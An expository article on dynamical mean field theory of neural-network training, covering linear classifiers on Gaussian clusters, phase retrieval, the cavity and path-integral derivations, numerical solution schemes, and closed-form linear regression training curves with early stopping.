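# Dynamical mean field theory of learning: linear classifiers, phase retrieval and other solved cases

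## Background: training curves when data and parameters are both numerous

Dynamical mean field theory (DMFT) is a method from the statistical physics of disordered systems, whose many parts interact through fixed random couplings. In machine learning, it predicts how a model's errors change during training when the model has very many adjustable parameters and training examples. It replaces the equations of motion of all the parameters with one effective random equation, whose coefficients are averages over its own solutions. Bordelon (2026), in *Dynamical Mean Field Theory, Random Matrices and Learning in High Dimensions*, summarizes this as a large random system turning into a "single-site stochastic process with self-consistent noise and memory". A site here is one parameter, and the memory represents the other parameters' responses to it. Where the randomness comes from the training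 data, the solved models are mostly simple, such as linear regression, a single artificial neuron or a network with one hidden layer. For these models, DMFT predicts the whole training curve, not only its end point.

### Training as descent on a loss

A model with weights w turns an input vector x, which has d components, into a prediction f(w, x). The training set holds n examples, each an input x_μ with its label y_μ. The training loss adds up a penalty ℓ over all of them:

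L(w) = Σ_μ ℓ(y_μ, f(w, x_μ))

Gradient descent lowers L by repeatedly moving the weights a short step in the direction in which L falls fastest. As the step length goes to zero, training time t becomes continuous and the weights follow gradient flow, dw/dt = −∇L(w). Practitioners usually use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead, which computes the gradient at each step on a random portion of the data, called a mini-batch.

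Training error is the error on the examples that gradient descent uses. Test error, or generalisation error, is the error on new examples from the same distribution, and the generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss. Training and test error can differ widely. *Dynamical mean-field theory for stochastic gradient descent in Gaussian mixture classification* (Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) followed a linear classifier that ended up classifying every training example correctly while its test error stayed well above zero. In the same runs, the test error fell and then rose, so the final test error depended on when training stopped.

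Knowing a loss function's minima is not generally enough to tell which one gradient descent will reach. The path hardly matters if the loss has no bad minima, and some models provably have none. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review the proof that deep linear networks with squared loss have no suboptimal local minima. But descent can also succeed when bad minima exist. Urbani (2024), in *Statistical physics of complex systems*, describes the spiked matrix-tensor model, where the task is to recover a hidden vector from a noisy matrix and a noisy higher-order array built from that vector. Gradient descent succeeds there at noise levels where the loss still has exponentially many spurious minima, all unrelated to the hidden vector. In experiments on deep networks, however, SGD has settled in minima with bad test error.

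In the linear classifier studied by Mignacco and colleagues, full-batch gradient descent with no penalty on weight size approaches the same final classifier from every starting point, but the lowest test error reached during training depends on the size of the initial weights.

### The proportional limit

Textbook statistics keeps d fixed and lets n grow. The training loss per example then approaches the average loss over the whole distribution, and the generalisation gap shrinks roughly as d/n. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) point out in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* that, with d fixed, one can also skip the early phase of SGD and assume that the weights are already near a good minimum. This assumption is unsafe in high dimension, because random starts concentrate near an uninformative point of the average loss, and the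 time it takes to leave that point depends on d.

DMFT works in the proportional limit, where the number of examples n and the dimension d both go to infinity while their ratio alpha = n/d stays fixed. For example, alpha = 2 for 1,000 examples in 500 dimensions and for 20,000 examples in 10,000 dimensions. Because d/n = 1/alpha does not vanish, a generalisation gap can remain in the limit, and DMFT can predict it.

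Scaling the number of examples n in proportion to the dimension d is natural because it keeps signal and noise comparable for every weight, however large the system. Suppose a hidden direction shifts every input slightly and the rest of the input is noise. In the usual normalisation, each example pushes a given weight by a systematic amount of order 1/d, always in the same direction, and by a random amount of order 1/√d, whose sign changes from example to example. Over n examples, the systematic pushes add up to order n/d = alpha, while the random ones partly cancel and leave a total of order √(n/d) = √alpha. With far fewer examples than dimensions, the noise would dominate, and with far more, it would become negligible, as in the textbook case.

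The other benefit of the limit is that certain averages stop being random. The simplest is the squared norm of the weights divided by d, which is the equal-time correlation function C(t,t) in DMFT notation. If the initial weights are independent Gaussians with variance R, then C(0,0) is an average of d independent terms and has mean R and standard deviation R√(2/d). It therefore varies from one start to another by about 6% at d = 500 and 1.4% at d = 10,000, and in the limit it equals R. The inner product between the weights and a hidden direction, divided by d, also stops being random in the limit, although single weights remain random throughout.

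Once training begins, the weights are no longer independent, because they have all responded to the same data. But any two weights influence each other only weakly, and the averages still settle on definite values. DMFT computes those values. It was first derived with non-rigorous methods from physics, and has since been proved for some models. In this limit, a training curve depends on alpha, the noise level, the loss and the statistics of the initial weights, but not on the particular data set. Although the theory takes d to infinity, simulated test errors in the two-cluster task of Mignacco and colleagues already agreed well with the predicted curves at d = 500.

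One first takes the dimension to infinity at a fixed training time, and only then considers long times. Bordelon warns that the reverse order can give a different answer.

### Data with a hidden direction

Measuring whether a model has learned anything requires a rule for it to find. The standard choice is to generate the data from a single hidden vector w*, with squared length d, which physicists call the teacher or the signal. If the label depends on the input only through its projection on w*, statisticians call this a single-index model.

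The overlap m = w·w*/d measures how closely the learned weights w align with the hidden direction w*. If training keeps the weights on the sphere |w|² = d, then m is the cosine of the angle between w and w*, and m = 1 means that w = w*. If the length of w is free, the cosine is m/√C(t,t).

A random start in high dimension is almost perpendicular to w*, with an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d = 10,000. Ben Arous and colleagues define two degrees of success for weights on the sphere. An algorithm achieves weak recovery if, for some fixed η > 0, its overlap is at least η with probability approaching one as d grows. It achieves strong recovery if the overlap approaches 1. A vector picked at random reaches even the overlap η required for weak recovery only with a probability that is exponentially small in d.

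Whether descent escapes from a nearly perpendicular start depends on the curvature of the loss, which is given by the Hessian, the d × d matrix of second derivatives of L. If the gradient vanishes at a point and all the Hessian's eigenvalues are positive, the point is a local minimum and traps gradient flow. A negative eigenvalue means the loss curves downward in some direction, along which the flow can escape. *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2020) gives the Hessian for a single neuron with weights on the sphere. It is a sum over examples of the matrix x_μ x_μᵀ times a number that depends on the prediction and the label, minus a multiple of the identity that comes from the constraint on length. The sum has alpha·d random terms in d dimensions, so random matrix theory applies, and the sign of the lowest eigenvalue can change as alpha grows.

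### Two tasks

The first task is to classify Gaussian clusters. Each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x_μ = y_μ v*/√d + √Δ z_μ

where v* is the hidden direction, z_μ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers and Δ sets the noise. The two cluster centres lie at distance 2 from each other, whereas a typical point lies about √(Δd) from its own centre, which is nearly 16 for Δ = 0.5 and d = 500. The clusters look hopelessly mixed, yet along v* the picture is clear enough, with means of ±1 and a spread of √Δ. A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x, and its test error is ½ erfc(m/√(2ΔC(t,t))), where erfc is the complementary error function, which falls from 1 towards 0 as its argument grows from zero. Two deterministic numbers, m and C(t,t), thus fix the test error at every moment. For Δ = 0.5 a classifier that knew v* exactly would still err on about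 8% of new points. With the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−v)), where v is the label times w·x/√d, training is a convex problem, so there are no bad minima to fall into and any interesting behaviour has to come from the data and the timing.

Phase retrieval is harder, and its loss is not convex. The task is to recover w* from the absolute values, or the squares, of its projections on known random vectors. It arises in optics, acoustics and quantum mechanics, where intensities are easier to measure than phases. Mignacco, Urbani and Zdeborová (2021), in *Stochasticity helps to navigate rough landscapes*, treat it as learning by a single neuron. The random vectors are the inputs, the absolute values are the labels, and the loss per example is ¼(h² − h₀²)², where h and h₀ are the projections of the input on w and on w*. This loss is unchanged when w changes sign, so w* and −w* are equally good answers.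 At m = 0 the average loss therefore has no slope towards either, and close to m = 0 the pull towards w* is proportional to m. From a random start the overlap grows like e^(ct)/√d for some rate c, and it takes a time of about (log d)/(2c) to reach a fixed size. In the proportional limit, it is still zero at any fixed time. Mignacco and colleagues therefore start their DMFT equations from an overlap above zero, called an informed or warm start. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues quote the minimum amounts of data needed, which are known from other methods. Below alpha = 0.5 no estimator beats a random guess, above alpha = 1 exact recovery is possible in principle, and above alpha = 1.13 an efficient iterative algorithm, approximate message passing, achieves it.

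### From spin glasses to learning

The method grew out of a difficulty with spin glasses, magnetic materials in which the interactions between the atomic moments ("spins") have random signs. In the 1970s, physicists computed the equilibrium state of an idealised spin glass with the replica method, which averages over several copies of the system and then lets the number of copies go to zero. The simplest version gave a negative entropy at low temperature, and there were infinitely many ways to repair it. Sompolinsky and Zippelius studied the dynamics instead. Their short paper *Dynamic Theory of the Spin-Glass Phase* (1981) gave exact averaged equations for a model in which every spin interacts with every other. The full account, *Relaxational dynamics of the Edwards-Anderson model* (1982), reduced the motion to a single spin driven by correlated noise and by its own past. The probabilities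 of all possible trajectories add up to one whatever the interactions are, so they could average over the interactions directly, without replicas.

In 1993, Cugliandolo and Kurchan used such equations in *Analytical Solution of the Off-Equilibrium Dynamics of a Long Range Spin-Glass Model* to solve the long-time behaviour of a model in which spins interact in groups of three or more. They took the system size to infinity before taking time to infinity. At low temperature the system never reaches equilibrium. Instead it ages, which means that it changes more slowly the longer it has been running. The correlation between its states at a late time t and an earlier time t' depends only on the ratio t'/t once both times are long and well apart. The energy settles at a threshold level, above many deeper minima that the dynamics never reaches, so the best minima are, in their words, "quite irrelevant"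 to where the system goes.

A model of learning received the same treatment in full only much later. In *Out-of-equilibrium dynamical mean-field equations for the perceptron model*, Agoritsas, Biroli and colleagues (2017) mention early attempts and then derive the equations for the perceptron, a single neuron that has to satisfy alpha·d random constraints. They derive them in two ways, first by adding one weight to a large system and working out how the rest responds, and then with path integrals. However, their labels were random, so there was no rule to learn and no meaningful test error, and they left the numerical solution to later work. DMFT for the spiked matrix-tensor model did include a hidden vector, but that problem cannot combine zero loss with positive test error, which is the case that makes learning puzzling.

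Mignacco and colleagues closed this gap in 2020. They extended the perceptron derivation to clustered data with meaningful labels, weights of unconstrained length and mini-batches, and obtained training and test error from the same equations. In the same year, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues studied phase retrieval from a random start, using simulations and the Hessian rather than DMFT. They traced the failures at small alpha to threshold states, which are high-loss, barely stable points where the descent stalls. The DMFT of phase retrieval with an informed start followed in 2021.

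### Another "mean field"

The term "mean field" also names a different theory in machine learning, which concerns networks with one hidden layer whose number of neurons goes to infinity. The theory describes such a network as a distribution over neurons, and training changes this distribution according to a partial differential equation, as Huang and Deng explain. In the proportional limit, the amount of data and the input dimension grow instead, and the network may be a single neuron. Mignacco and colleagues state that their use of the term is unrelated to the width of a hidden layer.

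Theorists also apply DMFT to very wide networks, including deep ones, where the random initial weights play the role that random data play for a single neuron. The dynamics reduce to one representative neuron with noise and memory, so the mathematics looks much the same, although here it is the network's width that goes to infinity.

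## How dynamical mean field theory reduces training to one effective equation

A model's output on a training example has a different distribution from its output on a new example, and most of the work in DMFT is computing the difference. For a new input x, the weights and the input are independent, so the output h = w·x/√d is a sum of d small independent terms and is therefore Gaussian, with variance C(t,t). This argument fails for a training input because the weights depend on it through earlier gradient descent updates. *Rigorous Asymptotics for First-Order Algorithms Through the Dynamical Cavity Method* (Dandi, Gamarnik and colleagues, 2026) starts from the false assumption that training outputs are Gaussian too. The resulting equations have the right Gaussian part but lack a term that does not shrink as the dimension grows.

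The effective equation can be derived with the cavity method. One adds a single element to a large system, calculates the rest of the system's response to first order, and then treats the new element as statistically equivalent to the old ones. A learning problem has two kinds of element, examples and weights, so one applies the argument once to each kind.

### Equations of motion

Let ℓ(y, h) be the loss on an example with label y and output h, and let ℓ' and ℓ'' be its first and second derivatives with respect to h. With a ridge penalty (λ/2)|w|², which discourages long weight vectors, full-batch gradient flow reads

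dw/dt = −λw − Σ_μ ℓ'(y_μ, h_μ) x_μ/√d

We assume that the inputs have independent standard Gaussian components, that the labels depend on the input x only through h₀ = w*·x/√d, and that the starting weights do not depend on the data.

The inner product of both sides with w*/d gives an equation for the overlap:

dm/dt = −λm − α⟨h₀ ℓ'(y, h)⟩

The angle brackets denote an average over the training examples, and the factor α appears because there are αd examples. The equation is not closed, because the average depends on how the outputs are distributed over the training set.

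The inputs look the same in every direction, so one can choose axes such that w* lies along the first. The other d − 1 coordinates of w are then statistically equivalent, and none of them has a target to reach. Call them the ordinary weights. The correlation function splits into two parts,

C(t,t') = m(t)m(t') + C⊥(t,t')

where C⊥ is the average over ordinary weights. The output splits in the same way into h = m h₀ + u, where u is the contribution of the ordinary weights.

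### Adding one example

The derivation compares a training run on n examples with a second run that starts from the same weights and includes one more example, with input x and label y. The weights w(t) of the first run are independent of x, so the output they would give on the extra example, ζ(t) = w(t)·x/√d, is Gaussian, with ⟨ζ(t)ζ(t')⟩ = C(t,t').

In the second run, the extra example exerts a force −ℓ'(y, h(s)) x_j/√d on weight j at every time s. The force is of order 1/√d, so first-order perturbation theory is enough. Write δw_i(t)/δH_j(s) for the change in weight i at time t per unit of a small push H_j on weight j at time s. The weights shift, and the output on the extra example shifts with them by

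−∫₀ᵗ ds ℓ'(y, h(s)) · (1/d) Σ_ij x_i x_j δw_i(t)/δH_j(s)

The terms with i ≠ j have random signs and their sum is only of order 1/√d. In the terms with i = j, the factor x_i² averages to one. What survives is the response function, R(t,s) = (1/d) Σ_i δw_i(t)/δH_i(s), and so

h(t) = ζ(t) − ∫₀ᵗ R(t,s) ℓ'(y, h(s)) ds

In this formula, the Gaussian part ζ has the same distribution as the output on a new example, so the whole generalisation gap comes from the integral, which is the effect of having trained on this example. At each earlier time s, the example pulled the weights towards fitting its own label, and R(t,s) gives how much of that pull remains at time t. If R were zero, training and test loss would be equal.

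Unlike plain gradient descent, approximate message passing has a correction in its update rule that cancels the integral. This leaves only the Gaussian term in the expansion of Dandi and colleagues.

### Adding one weight

The formula for h(t) needs C and R, which describe the weights. To find them, add one ordinary weight ω to the system. It brings a new component z_μ to every input, and these components are independent standard Gaussians. The force on ω is

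−Σ_μ ℓ'(y_μ, h_μ(t)) z_μ/√d

If the rest of the system did not react to ω, the outputs h_μ would be independent of the z_μ. The force would then be a Gaussian noise ξ(t) with mean zero and covariance

M_C(t,t') = α⟨ℓ'(y, h(t)) ℓ'(y, h(t'))⟩

But ω shifts the output on example μ by P_μ(t) = z_μ ω(t)/√d, and this shift feeds back on ω in two ways.

One effect is immediate. A shift P_μ changes the slope ℓ' by ℓ'' P_μ, because the loss is curved. Multiplying by −z_μ/√d and summing over the examples gives a force −λ̂(t) ω(t), with

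λ̂(t) = α⟨ℓ''(y, h(t))⟩

The other effect takes time. A shift at time s alters the forces on all the other weights, which then move differently, and this changes the slopes ℓ' at later times t. The resulting force on ω is an integral over its own past, ∫₀ᵗ M_R(t,s) ω(s) ds, with the memory kernel

M_R(t,s) = −α⟨δℓ'(y, h(t))/δP(s)⟩  for s < t

Only the response of each example to its own shift matters here. Agoritsas and colleagues explain that the response of one example to a shift of another is of order 1/d, and these cross terms vanish in the sum. (They print M_R with a minus sign in the derivation and without it in their summary. The minus sign is the one that follows from the derivation.)

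Together, the forces give

dω/dt = −(λ + λ̂(t)) ω(t) + ∫₀ᵗ M_R(t,s) ω(s) ds + ξ(t)

Nothing distinguishes ω from the other ordinary weights, so each of them obeys this equation with its own independent copy of the noise.

### The effective equation, term by term

The coefficients λ̂, M_C and M_R are averages over the outputs on training examples, so the theory still needs an equation of motion for those outputs. Agoritsas and colleagues obtain it by returning to the added example. They write the equation for every weight in its presence, multiply by x_i/√d and sum over i. The example's own force on any one weight is of order 1/√d, but all d of these forces line up with x, and in the sum they give a contribution of order one. The result is the effective equation for a typical training example:

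du/dt = −(λ + λ̂(t)) u(t) + ∫₀ᵗ M_R(t,s) u(s) ds + ξ(t) − ℓ'(y, m(t)h₀ + u(t))

Here h₀ is a standard Gaussian variable that stays fixed during training, y is its label, and u(0) is Gaussian with variance C⊥(0,0). The noise ξ has covariance M_C. Angle brackets now denote averages over solutions of this single equation, each with fresh draws of h₀, u(0) and ξ.

The last term, −ℓ', is the example's direct effect on its own output. It is the only nonlinear term, and without it u would be Gaussian.

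The noise ξ comes from all the other examples, whose inputs have small random overlaps with this one. Full-batch gradient flow is deterministic once the data and starting weights are fixed, so ξ is not thermal noise. It differs from one example to the next, and its values at distant times are correlated because the same examples contribute to it throughout training. If training reaches a point where ℓ' = 0 for every example, ξ becomes zero.

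The coefficient λ̂ acts like a ridge penalty, damping the weights even when the explicit penalty λ is zero. Mignacco and colleagues therefore call it a dynamically self-generated regularisation. It can be negative where a non-convex loss curves downwards on average, and it then amplifies u.

λ̂ alone overstates the damping because the memory kernel cancels part of it. For the squared loss ½(h − y)², the curvature is one, so λ̂ = α at all times. The response functions that Bordelon derives for linear regression imply that M_R, integrated over all past times, tends to 1 if α is above one and to α if it is below. For slow motion, half of the damping therefore remains at α = 2. None remains at α = 0.5, because 500 examples in 1,000 dimensions leave 500 directions in which the training loss exerts no force.

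M_R is thus the delayed reaction of the rest of the model. When a weight moves, the outputs shift and the loss immediately produces a force opposing the change. The other weights then adjust and make part of the correction, so this force weakens over time.

The equation for ω also determines the correlation and response functions. For t > t',

∂R(t,t')/∂t = −(λ + λ̂(t)) R(t,t') + ∫ from t' to t of M_R(t,s) R(s,t') ds

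with R = 1 immediately after the push and R = 0 before it. The correlation of the ordinary weights obeys

∂C⊥(t,t')/∂t = −(λ + λ̂(t)) C⊥(t,t') + ∫₀ᵗ M_R(t,s) C⊥(s,t') ds + ∫₀^t' M_C(t,s) R(t',s) ds

The last integral arises because the noise at time t is correlated with the noise at earlier times s, which has already displaced the weight by time t'. When t' = t, the right-hand side equals half the rate of change of C⊥(t,t), and adding m(t)² to C⊥(t,t) gives C(t,t). The same calculation therefore gives both the training loss, which is the average of ℓ(y, h) over solutions of the effective equation, and the values of m and C(t,t), which determine the test error.

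### Changes for other models

Few of these steps depend on the particular model. For the two Gaussian clusters, the output becomes

h = y m + √Δ (m z₀ + u)

where Δ is the noise level and z₀ is the projection of the noise vector z on the hidden direction. The example's own force gains a factor √Δ, and λ̂, M_C and M_R each gain a factor Δ. The overlap follows

dm/dt = −λm − α⟨(y + √Δ z₀) ℓ'(y, h)⟩

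In this equation, the term with y pulls the weights toward the cluster centres, even at m = 0. If training with the logistic loss starts from weights close to zero, ℓ' is −y/2 for every example and the overlap grows at rate α/2 from the start. In phase retrieval, the corresponding average ⟨h₀ ℓ'⟩ is zero at m = 0, so training needs an informed initialization.

When the weights are constrained to a sphere, a time-dependent multiplier replaces λ, as in Mignacco and colleagues' work on phase retrieval. With C(t,t) fixed at one, the multiplier is −α⟨h ℓ'⟩, which exactly cancels any growth in the weights' length. With mini-batches, each ℓ' also has a factor that is one while the example is in the batch and zero otherwise.

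The starting weights matter more, because both cavity steps assume that they are independent of the data. Agoritsas and colleagues also treat starting weights drawn from thermal equilibrium on the same loss. These depend on the data, which adds a term tying the motion of each weight to its starting value. Spectral initialisation, a common practical choice for phase retrieval, has the same dependence because it takes the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the data. Mignacco and colleagues use their informed start, which is random apart from its overlap, as a stand-in and leave spectral initialisation itself to later work.

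### The path-integral route

A second derivation, the path integral, averages over all the data at once instead of adding elements. Mignacco (2022) gives it in detail in her thesis, *Statistical physics insights on the dynamics and generalisation of artificial neural networks*. It starts from a generating functional Z, an integral over all trajectories w(t) with a delta function that keeps only those obeying gradient flow. Exactly one trajectory does so for given data and initial weights, so Z = 1 and one can average it directly, without replicas. Writing the delta function as a Fourier integral introduces an auxiliary variable for each weight at each time. If the outputs h_μ also become integration variables, with auxiliary variables of their own, the inputs enter the exponent linearly and the Gaussian average over them is elementary. After the average, the weights appear only through m,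 C and R, where R is the correlation between a weight and its auxiliary variable. The integrand takes the form exp(d·S), where S is a function of these quantities that does not grow with d. As d goes to infinity, the stationary point of S dominates the integral, and setting the derivatives of S to zero gives the same equations as the cavity argument. Bordelon adds that the second derivatives of S give the fluctuations around this point, which are of order 1/√d. The path integral extends more easily than the cavity argument to complicated models and finite-size corrections, but it shows less directly where each term comes from.

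### Memory in two steps of linear regression

Linear regression shows the effect of memory after only two steps. Let the labels be y = h₀, without noise, and let the loss be the average of the squared errors over the examples rather than their sum, as in Bordelon's treatment. A gradient step of size η then changes the weights by

(η/α) Σ_μ (h₀,μ − h_μ) x_μ/√d

(Under the averaged loss everything happens alpha times more slowly than under the summed loss, so training times from the two conventions differ by that factor.)

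Training starts from w = 0, and q = 1 − m is the fraction of the signal still unlearned. Each step lowers q by η⟨h₀(h₀ − h)⟩, where the average runs over the training examples. This follows from taking the inner product of the step with w*/d. Here η = 0.5 and alpha = 2.

Before the first step, all outputs are zero, so the error on each example is h₀. The mean squared error is ⟨h₀²⟩ = 1, and q falls from 1 to 0.5.

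After the first step, the error on a new example would contain 0.5 h₀ plus a random part unrelated to h₀. A training example's own contribution to that step moved the weights by (η/α) h₀ x/√d. Because |x|²/d is one, this raised the output on that example by a further (η/α) h₀ = 0.25 h₀, so its error contains 0.25 h₀ instead of 0.5 h₀. The second step therefore lowers q by 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and leaves 0.375 of the signal unlearned. A second step on fresh examples would have lowered q by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and left 0.25 unlearned.

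Random matrix theory gives the same number. Two steps multiply the error vector w* − w by (1 − ηS)², where S is the average of x_μ x_μᵀ over the examples. Its eigenvalues have mean 1 and mean square 1 + 1/α, so the unlearned fraction is

1 − 2η + η²(1 + 1/α) = 1 − 1 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375

Reusing the data adds η²/α = 0.125 to (1 − η)². This term would be 0.025 at α = 10 and 0.25 at α = 1. At α = 1, the second step would make no progress towards w*, because the first step would already have removed the part of every training error that points to the signal.

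In the notation of the cavity argument, the shift of 0.25 h₀ is the term −∫Rℓ', with a response of η/α after one step. After more steps, each training output depends on all its earlier corrections, so DMFT needs functions of two times.

### Solving the equations numerically

For most losses nobody can solve the effective equation in closed form. The coefficients determine the statistics of u, and the statistics of u determine the coefficients, so the usual method goes round this loop until nothing changes. Eissfeller and Opper introduced it for spin systems in 1992. Mignacco and colleagues use it in this form:

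1. Guess m(t), λ̂(t), M_C and M_R on a grid of times.
2. Draw many independent copies of h₀, u(0) and the noise ξ, and solve the effective equation for each copy.
3. Average over the copies to get new values of the coefficients, and integrate the equation for m.
4. Mix the new values with the old ones to prevent oscillations, and repeat from step 2.

The first guess can be crude. For phase retrieval, Mignacco and colleagues hold the overlap at its starting value, set M_R to zero, and set M_C at unequal times to a tenth of its initial value at equal times. Because M_R is a derivative, updating it requires computing T(t,s), the change in u(t) per unit shift of the output at time s, for each copy. T(t,s) satisfies a linear equation with its own memory integral, and averaging ℓ''(y, h(t)) T(t,s) over the copies gives M_R up to the factor −α. Once the coefficients have converged, a single forward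 pass through time yields C and R.

In principle, the iteration cannot converge to a wrong solution, because the coefficients at any time depend only on earlier times and so the starting conditions determine the solution uniquely. For the same reason, the iteration becomes accurate at early times before late ones. Mignacco plots the overlap and the training loss for a three-cluster task after 20, 30 and up to 100 rounds, over a window of about 120 units of time in steps of 0.2.

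If the spacing of the time grid equals the learning rate, the discretised equations describe gradient descent with steps of that size as well as the continuous flow. Mignacco and colleagues chose the grid this way for the clustering task, with a spacing of 0.2 in both theory and simulation. For phase retrieval they used a finer grid, with a spacing typically between 0.001 and 0.01.

Long training times require a lot of storage and computation. With K time steps, each kernel has about K² entries. Solving the effective equation for one copy takes about K² operations, because the memory integral at each step runs over all earlier steps. Following T(t,s) takes about K³ operations per copy, and so does the final pass for C and R. Doubling the training time at a fixed step size therefore quadruples the storage and multiplies the computing time by about eight, even if the number of rounds stays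 the same. With a step of 0.01, training up to t = 10 needs kernels with a million entries. The simulations of phase retrieval by Mignacco and colleagues run up to t = 1,000, which at the same step size would need kernels with 10 billion entries, or 80 gigabytes each at double precision. Sampling also adds an error that falls only as one over the square root of the number of copies.

Simulating gradient descent directly takes arithmetic proportional to n times d per step, so the total grows with the size of the system but only linearly with training time. For d = 500 and a few hundred steps, simulating the model takes much less arithmetic than solving its DMFT equations. Solving them is still useful because the solution has no finite-size error and separates the effects of noise, damping and memory, which are combined in a simulated training curve.

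With the squared loss and a linear model, the sampling is unnecessary. The slope ℓ' is linear in the output, so u stays Gaussian and the equations for m, C and R form a closed system.

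## Linear regression: training curves in closed form

For a linear model with squared loss, gradient flow has an exact solution, and the whole test curve reduces to one integral. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) solves the flow separately for each direction in weight space and averages the result with random matrix theory. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2026) obtains the same result from DMFT.

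### One equation per direction

Let the labels be y_μ = w*·x_μ/√d + ε_μ, where the noise ε_μ has variance σ² and the hidden vector w* has squared length r²d. Training starts from w = 0 and uses the averaged loss, as in the two-step example above. The error vector e = w* − w then obeys

de/dt = −S e − (1/α) Σ_μ ε_μ x_μ/√d

where S is again the average of x_μ x_μᵀ. Each eigenvalue s of S is the variance of the training inputs along the corresponding eigenvector. In these directions the equation splits into d separate ones:

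de_s/dt = −s e_s − σ√(s/α) g

Here g is a standard Gaussian number that stays fixed during training. The solution is

e_s(t) = e_s(0) exp(−st) − σ g (1 − exp(−st))/√(αs)

Squaring this and averaging over all directions gives the excess test error, which is the test loss minus the noise variance σ² that no model can remove:

E(t) = ∫ ρ(s) [ r² exp(−2st) + (σ²/α)(1 − exp(−st))²/s ] ds

The r² term is the part of the signal not yet learned, and it falls from the start. The σ² term starts at zero and rises because the weights also fit the label noise. Both terms change at the rate s, so the model learns slowly in directions where the training inputs vary little. These directions also end with the most fitted noise, σ²/(αs), because reproducing a given label error takes larger weights when the inputs are small.

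The density ρ(s) is the Marchenko-Pastur law:

ρ(s) = (α/(2πs)) √((s₊ − s)(s − s₋)),  s± = (1 ± 1/√α)²

If α is below one, a fraction 1 − α of the eigenvalues is exactly zero. The inputs have variance one in every direction, so s varies only because the sample is finite. At α = 2 the eigenvalues run from 0.086 to 2.91.

### The same law from the response function

In linear regression, the response function R depends only on the time τ since the push. It is an average of exponential decays, R(τ) = ∫ ρ(s) exp(−sτ) ds, so its Laplace transform is R̂(z) = ∫ ρ(s)/(z + s) ds. We can determine this transform from the two cavity steps without knowing ρ.

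Adding an example shows that training on it multiplies its error by K(z) = 1/(1 + R̂(z)/α), relative to the error on a new example. Adding a weight shows that the other weights' reactions damp it with the same K, which combines the immediate damping with the memory kernel, so that R̂(z) = 1/(z + K(z)). Eliminating K leaves a quadratic equation:

(z/α) R̂² + (z + 1 − 1/α) R̂ − 1 = 0

At z = −s, the solutions are complex exactly when s lies between s₋ and s₊. The size of the imaginary part, divided by π, is the Marchenko-Pastur density. (Bordelon and Pehlevan print the density without its prefactor α, which Bordelon restores in his tutorial.)

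The response function even gives the test curve directly, with no eigenvalues in sight:

E(t) = r² R(2t) + (2σ²/α) ∫₀ᵗ [R(u) − R(2u)] du

### Early stopping, direction by direction

Take α = 2, σ² = 0.5 and r² = 1. The excess test error starts at 1 and ends at σ²/(α − 1) = 0.5. In between it goes lower than that. A direction's contribution, the expression in square brackets in E(t), stops falling when exp(st) = 1 + αsr²/σ², that is, at

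t*(s) = ln(1 + αsr²/σ²)/s

For s = 1 this is ln 5, or about 1.6. The unlearned signal is then 1/25 = 0.04 and the fitted noise is 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.16, so the total contribution is 0.20. It then rises to 0.25.

| Eigenvalue s | Best time t* | Contribution at t* | Final contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.086 (smallest) | 3.4 | 0.74 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2.91 (largest) | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

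Every contribution starts at 1. All of them fall until t = 0.87 and all rise after t = 3.4, so the best time to stop lies between these times. Numerical integration puts it at about 2.25, where E is 0.29, with 0.11 from unlearned signal and 0.18 from fitted noise. Most of the later increase in E comes from the few directions with small s. Those with s below 0.25 end up with more error than they started with. The training loss keeps falling even after the test loss starts to rise, from 1.5 at the start to 0.31 at the best stopping time and 0.25 at the end.

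Unlike a single stopping time, a ridge penalty can suit all directions at once. When its strength equals the noise-to-signal ratio, it gives each direction exactly the contribution listed under t*. In this example, the best ridge solution has an excess error of 0.281, compared with 0.290 for the best stopping time. Advani and Saxe found the two errors within 3% of each other at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, with the largest difference near α = 1. No method beats the best ridge penalty when the noise and the hidden weights are both Gaussian, so early stopping is close to optimal here. The best stopping time grows roughly with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio.

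Without label noise, E(t) only decreases, so there is no reason to stop training early. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that this depends on the symmetry of S. If the inputs first pass through a fixed random projection, a product of two random matrices determines how the error evolves. This product is not symmetric, so the test error can rise even with noiseless labels.

Label noise does not always make early stopping useful either. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, studied kernel regression, which predicts a label from the similarity between a new input and each training input. A fraction ε of their labels are random, and the rest follow the sign of a linear function. In the proportional limit, the nonlinear part of a smooth kernel affects only the similarity of an example with itself. This lets the model fit every training label, but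 on new inputs the fully trained model predicts like ridge regression with penalty b, the strength of the nonlinear part relative to the linear part. Early stopping helps only if b is below π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1, which is 0.94 for ε = 0.1. This threshold is again the best ridge penalty, the ratio of the label variance that a linear function cannot predict to the variance that it can. A kernel at the threshold has its lowest test error once it has fitted all the random labels, and no other kernel in the family does better at any time. A purely linear model has b = 0, so early stopping always helps it if the labels are noisy.

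The question came from an experiment on photographs. Convolutional networks were trained to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 images, 1,400 of which showed cars with random labels. The test error of small or shallow networks eventually rose, but larger and deeper ones did best after they had fitted every random label. The kernel theory shows that such behaviour is possible but does not explain how a network acquires the right balance.

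### The peak at α = 1

The final error depends on the average of 1/s over the nonzero eigenvalues. As α approaches one from above, the smallest eigenvalue (1 − 1/√α)² goes to zero, and the average diverges. For a start at zero the final excess error is

- σ²/(α − 1) for α > 1
- (1 − α) r² + σ² α/(1 − α) for α < 1

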